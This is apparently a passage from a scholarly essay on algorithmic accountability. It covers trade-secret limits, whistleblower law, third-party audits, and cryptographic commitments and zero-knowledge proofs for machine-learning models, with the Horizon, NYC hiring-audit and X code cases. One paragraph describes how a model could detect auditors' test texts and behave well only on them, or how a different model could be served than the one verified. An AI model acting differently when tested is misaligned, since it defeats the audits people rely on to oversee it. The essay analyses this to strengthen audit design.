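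Bloch-Wehba's own account shows that existing access laws are weak. The federal Freedom of Information Act covers only records that an agency controls, which often excludes software licensed from a vendor, and it exempts trade secrets. In one study of federal agencies, nearly half of the 157 uses of AI came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. Requests to state and local governments can fail too. Selbst cites research by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman in which only one of the governments they asked, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, responded fully. Bloch-Wehba therefore wants agencies to consider openness when they choose between bids, and to make contracts conditional on sharing data. Reisman and colleagues would also require vendors to waive secrecy over testing and validation.

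### Secrecy claims

Desai and Kroll wanted to protect trade secrets and prevent gaming, but a company may also claim secrecy to hide a defect or avoid a lawsuit. Katyal points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, so companies can just assert that it does. In 2005 North Carolina required makers of electronic voting machines to deposit their code with an agent approved by the state elections board. Although this did not make the code public, the manufacturer Diebold fought the requirement in court and eventually left the state rather than comply.

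A regulator can avoid part of this conflict by asking for information other than the code. Suppose an agency reviews 1,000 eligible applicants from each of two districts and finds that its software wrongly refused 20 in one and 90 in the other. If the agency publishes these figures, residents can demand a reason for the difference, but the figures would not enable a competitor to rebuild the model or an applicant to cheat. The agency could also disclose what the model predicts, since a police force that says it is predicting crime may be predicting arrests instead. These disclosures do not require anyone to read the code, so Desai and Kroll's objection largely does not apply to them, although someone still has to check that the figures are true.

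### Whistleblowers

Desai and Kroll relied on whistleblowers as a backstop and also proposed a right to sue in the public interest. For this proposal they drew on the law professor Peter Menell, who had argued for a public policy exception to trade secret law so that insiders could report wrongdoing.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 contains such an exception. Someone who suspects a violation of law may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, or include it in a court filing under seal, without liability under trade secret law. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a newspaper. Katyal, who also builds on Menell's work, argues that employees could use this provision to report discriminatory algorithms. She cites figures showing that nearly 40% of corporate fraud cases were first detected through employee tips, compared with 16.5% through internal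 audits and 13.4% through management reviews.

An insider can avoid much of the difficulty of analysing software. In 2015 it emerged that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests than on the road. An outsider has to search a large program for such a trick without knowing what form it takes, but an engineer who worked on the program can point to the relevant lines. Others can then check those lines, which is easier than finding them, much as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

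Katyal concedes that whistleblowing is only a partial remedy. A lawyer who receives the code may learn little without data to run through it, and the act does not clearly protect experts the lawyer hires to examine it. Companies may respond by giving fewer employees access. The law is often unclear about what counts as discrimination, so an employee may not know whether she has anything to report. An insider may also have nothing to reveal if nobody at the company has measured how its model treats different groups. Katyal also recommends that companies write impact statements, which would give employees more information to act on.

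She agrees with much of Desai and Kroll's critique but insists that "accountability is impossible without some forms of transparency". Her article cites theirs in a passage on the limits of disclosing code, but for the point that audits can test only a small share of possible inputs. She then credits "Kroll and his coauthors" with observing that full transparency may destroy a trade secret or expose sensitive data. Her footnote cites page 38, which fits "Trust But Verify" but not *Accountable Algorithms*, which begins on page 633 of its journal. She thus blurs the two works, even though she is a careful reader and thanks both Desai and Kroll in her acknowledgements. She credits Menell for her whistleblower proposal, so it parallels theirs rather than drawing on it.

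California adopted stronger protection for a much narrower group in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The act protects employees of developers of the most powerful AI models who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. Their employers may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable person inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The ban on retaliation goes beyond the 2016 federal act, which gives whistleblowers only immunity. But SB 53 does not protect an engineer at a bank who discovers that its credit model penalises residents of one district.

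## Outside audits and cryptographic checks of real systems

Insiders will not report every fault and may not know about some, so outsiders also need ways to test a system. In a third-party audit, someone independent of both the system's developer and its user examines the system. The auditor may use white-box testing, with access to the code or other internals, or black-box testing, which relies on inputs and outputs alone.

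Desai and Kroll argued that an auditor can try only a small share of a program's possible inputs, so passing an audit guarantees little. They also wanted companies to let third parties test their software and to pay bounties for the faults those testers find. These views are compatible because a single failed test proves that a fault exists.

The law professor Pauline Kim defended audits more strongly in a reply to *Accountable Algorithms* by Kroll and colleagues. She argued that technical tools cannot reliably prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. Suppose an employer's model favours applicants who live near the office because they tend to stay longer, and most people who can afford to live there are white. A proof would confirm that the program follows its rule in every case, but someone would have to compare the results for different groups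 to discover the racial disparity.

Kroll and colleagues had suggested that the law might prevent an organisation from correcting a bias that an audit revealed. They cited *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates had done better. Kim replied that the ruling concerned action against identifiable people who had already taken the exam. In her view, an employer may still revise its algorithm for future applicants.

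### What sampling can establish

The share of possible inputs tested is a poor measure of what an audit can establish. If a model has thirty yes-or-no inputs, 10,000 random tests cover about 0.001% of the possible applications. But if a proportion p of real applications triggers a fault, the chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. An auditor who finds no fault can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the fault rate is below about 0.03%. The result would be the same for a model with sixty inputs, because the calculation does not depend on the number of possible applications.

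A lender that decides a million applications a year could still decide almost 300 of them wrongly. If 1% of applicants live in a particular district, about 100 of the tests will concern them, and the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate for their applications is below about 3%. She can test more applications from that district, but she first needs a reason to choose it.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Volkswagen's emissions software, one of Desai and Kroll's examples, broke this assumption because it could detect the official test. The cars could have passed ten thousand laboratory tests while exceeding the limit on every ordinary trip. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy without the source code, by driving the cars on the road with portable measuring equipment. The case therefore supports realistic outside tests more than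 it undermines outside testing in general.

### Committing to a rule and proving its use

Desai and Kroll's alternative requires the operator to produce evidence as it makes each decision. Before using a rule, the operator makes a cryptographic commitment to it by combining it with a long random number and publishing a short fingerprint calculated from the two. Nobody can work out the rule from the fingerprint, and the operator cannot feasibly find a different rule that matches it.

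The operator then logs each decision by committing to the applicant's data and the outcome. It can give the applicant a receipt, so that it cannot later delete or change the entry unnoticed. It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule produced this outcome from these data and reveals nothing else about the hidden rule or data. In a dispute, the operator opens the commitment to an authorised reviewer, such as a court, who reads the rule and checks it against the fingerprint. Kroll and colleagues designed the method to work even when all or part of the policy stays secret.

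A checker can verify a long calculation without repeating it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe a common way to do this, the sumcheck protocol, which reduces checking a sum of 2^30 terms (about 1.07 billion) to 30 short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random number and the prover replies with a simple formula that must fit its earlier claims. A prover who starts with a false total will almost certainly fail to keep the answers consistent. The protocol suits neural networks because most of their computation consists of large sums of products.

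The lender in the earlier example sets a higher income requirement for residents of one district. A resident rejected for this reason would receive a valid proof that the lender applied its committed rule. She would know that the lender had not changed the rule after seeing her application, but not that her address mattered. A regulator who opened the commitment would immediately see that it did. The regulator would also know that the lender had used this rule, whereas the Court of Justice gave CK no way to check which rule had been used in CK's case.

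### Proofs for machine-learning models

Recent work has made such proofs feasible for much larger models. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on how far a neural network's approval rates can differ between two groups. They calculate the limit from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and from aggregate statistics about each group. The alternative, running the model on a public dataset and proving every result, is slow, and a model that is fair on one dataset may be unfair on another.

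In a simple scorecard, if the groups' average monthly incomes differ by €200 and the model adds 0.01 points per euro, income contributes 2 points to the gap between their average scores. For a neural network, Zhang and colleagues also have to limit how much each layer can magnify such differences. Their method took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters. They estimate that an earlier method would have needed 343,000 seconds, or about four days, for a network with 62,000.

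Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed an audit for language models. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable, and the developer commits to the model. The measure could be, for example, how much better the model performs on one group's texts than on another's. The auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the model, and the auditor can check the proof in under half a second. Liang and colleagues share an argument with Desai and Kroll but do not cite them.

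The table shows how long it takes to produce several kinds of proof. A token is a word or part of a word, and fine-tuning is further training of an existing model.

| What the proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the gap between two groups' approval rates | 47 million | 343 seconds | Zhang and colleagues |
| Score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
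| Score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Liang and colleagues |
| One pass through 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | Just under 15 minutes | Xia and colleagues |
| One fine-tuning step | 3–13 billion | 122–249 seconds | Xia and colleagues |

Liang and colleagues got their times by measuring separate components on synthetic inputs and adding up the results. These times leave out the commitment, which takes another 138–206 seconds for the models with 1.1–1.5 billion parameters, though the developer only has to do it once per model.

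Proving every step of training is much harder. Xia and colleagues report that proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At the speeds in the table, a run of 1,000 steps would need between 34 and 69 hours of proving. Proving speeds vary widely between systems, however. Xia and colleagues also list the company Attestable, which reports proving the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one graphics processor. They warn against comparing such results directly because the hardware and security levels differ.

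A typical credit model is far smaller than these language models. For the lenders and agencies that Desai and Kroll mostly had in mind, the computation the proofs require is therefore no longer a convincing reason to reject their proposal. There is less evidence that the proposal works inside real organisations. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) presents a framework close to what Desai and Kroll wanted for regulated industries, in which a company gives auditors proofs to use in assessing compliance. It demonstrates the framework on financial risk but leaves case studies with companies to future work.

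These proofs do not solve the Volkswagen problem either. A company can commit to a model that detects test texts and behaves well only on them, so the auditor still has to choose texts that resemble ordinary use. The company can also serve customers a different model from the one that passed, unless it proves that their answers came from the committed model.

Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue more generally in *Don't Trust the Process* that researchers who design verifiable AI rely on shared, unexamined assumptions when they turn governance problems into computations. Dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes, and the public may trust a process that does not deserve it. In *FairZK*, for example, the fairness limit could rest on census statistics, but a lender's applicants may differ from the general population. The proof would then be mathematically valid but might not apply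 to the people the lender assesses.

### Contesting the rule

In *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, Hicks (2022) cites Desai and Kroll as an example of work on whether a system functioned correctly rather than whether its rules are legitimate. He argues that people also need to be able to contest the rules. A judge who receives a zero-knowledge proof learns only that "computer says yes" or "computer says no". An honest operator can use such proofs to defend itself, but someone harmed by a faulty system may get no evidence from them. The proofs also can't establish that the inputs were true. If a clerk enters an income of €1,500 instead of €2,500, the lender can still prove that it applied its rule correctly to the number entered.

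Hicks prefers logs that people can inspect and that the operator cannot secretly alter. He compares two designs for overseeing surveillance. In one, officials publish only statistics and a proof that they followed the authorised procedure. In the other, which Hicks developed with colleagues, auditors can see every request for personal data and individuals can see the requests about themselves. The second design keeps less secret, but it can expose abusive requests that followed the procedure.

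Desai and Kroll can partly answer Hicks's objection, because their scheme also includes logs and lets an authorised reviewer read the rule. The objection is strongest when the people affected have no access to such a reviewer or never learn what the reviewer saw.

He uses Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, to illustrate the problem. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, were responsible for any losses there. Errors in Horizon created false shortfalls, and the Post Office demanded repayment from subpostmasters or prosecuted them. English law presumed that computer evidence was reliable unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office had access to such evidence in a Known Error Log but did not disclose its contents, and no single defendant could afford to prove that Horizon was unreliable. The subpostmasters succeeded only after they pooled their money and evidence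 in a group lawsuit and forced the Post Office to disclose more. The government then had to set aside hundreds of millions of pounds for compensation.

A proof that Horizon had followed its program would not have helped the subpostmasters, because the errors were in the program. It could even have made the prosecutions more convincing. The error log was much more useful to them. It did not prove anything about a particular branch, but it gave them grounds to challenge the presumption of reliability. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could also alter branch accounts remotely. A tamper-evident log, which was part of Desai and Kroll's proposal, would have recorded those changes and could have helped the subpostmasters.

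### Evidence from audits in practice

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The city began to enforce the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

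These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in American discrimination cases. (If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is exactly 0.8.) Employers with worse results may have decided that they did not have to publish. The study supports Desai and Kroll's doubts about relying on outside scrutiny, but the main problem it found was that investigators could not tell who had to commission an audit, rather than that auditors tested too few inputs. Even published audits may mislead, and the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that inadequate ones can obscure a system's problems.

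The social network X offers a more direct test of disclosure. In 2023 it voluntarily published much of the code that selects posts for users' timelines, and in 2025 it published a major update. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited this release, about 615,000 lines of code. They started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back to the components and data behind it, setting aside code that the live system never runs. They then graded each component by how much an outsider could learn about it. The release contains both the logic and the actual values for some components, but for others it contains only the logic, a call to a hidden service, or a name. For example, the code by default multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, but X can use another number in practice.

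Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Most of the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The problem grew in 2025 when X gave its language model, Grok, a role in moderation and ranking without publishing the model's weights or instructions. The 2023 code, which the system no longer uses, also contained 36 references to settings that an auditor could have mistaken for further gaps.

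The audit of X's published code strongly supports Desai and Kroll's claim that disclosing code is not enough, but undecidability had little to do with it. The auditors were mainly missing files and settings. The disclosure was still useful because it enabled Bekavac and Mayer to specify what else X would have to release. EU regulators can already require very large platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems. Outsiders still cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Cryptographic commitments and proofs could address this problem if X agreed to produce them.

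AI developers' reports about their own models have similar gaps. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers. By its criteria, outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims using only the information released with them.
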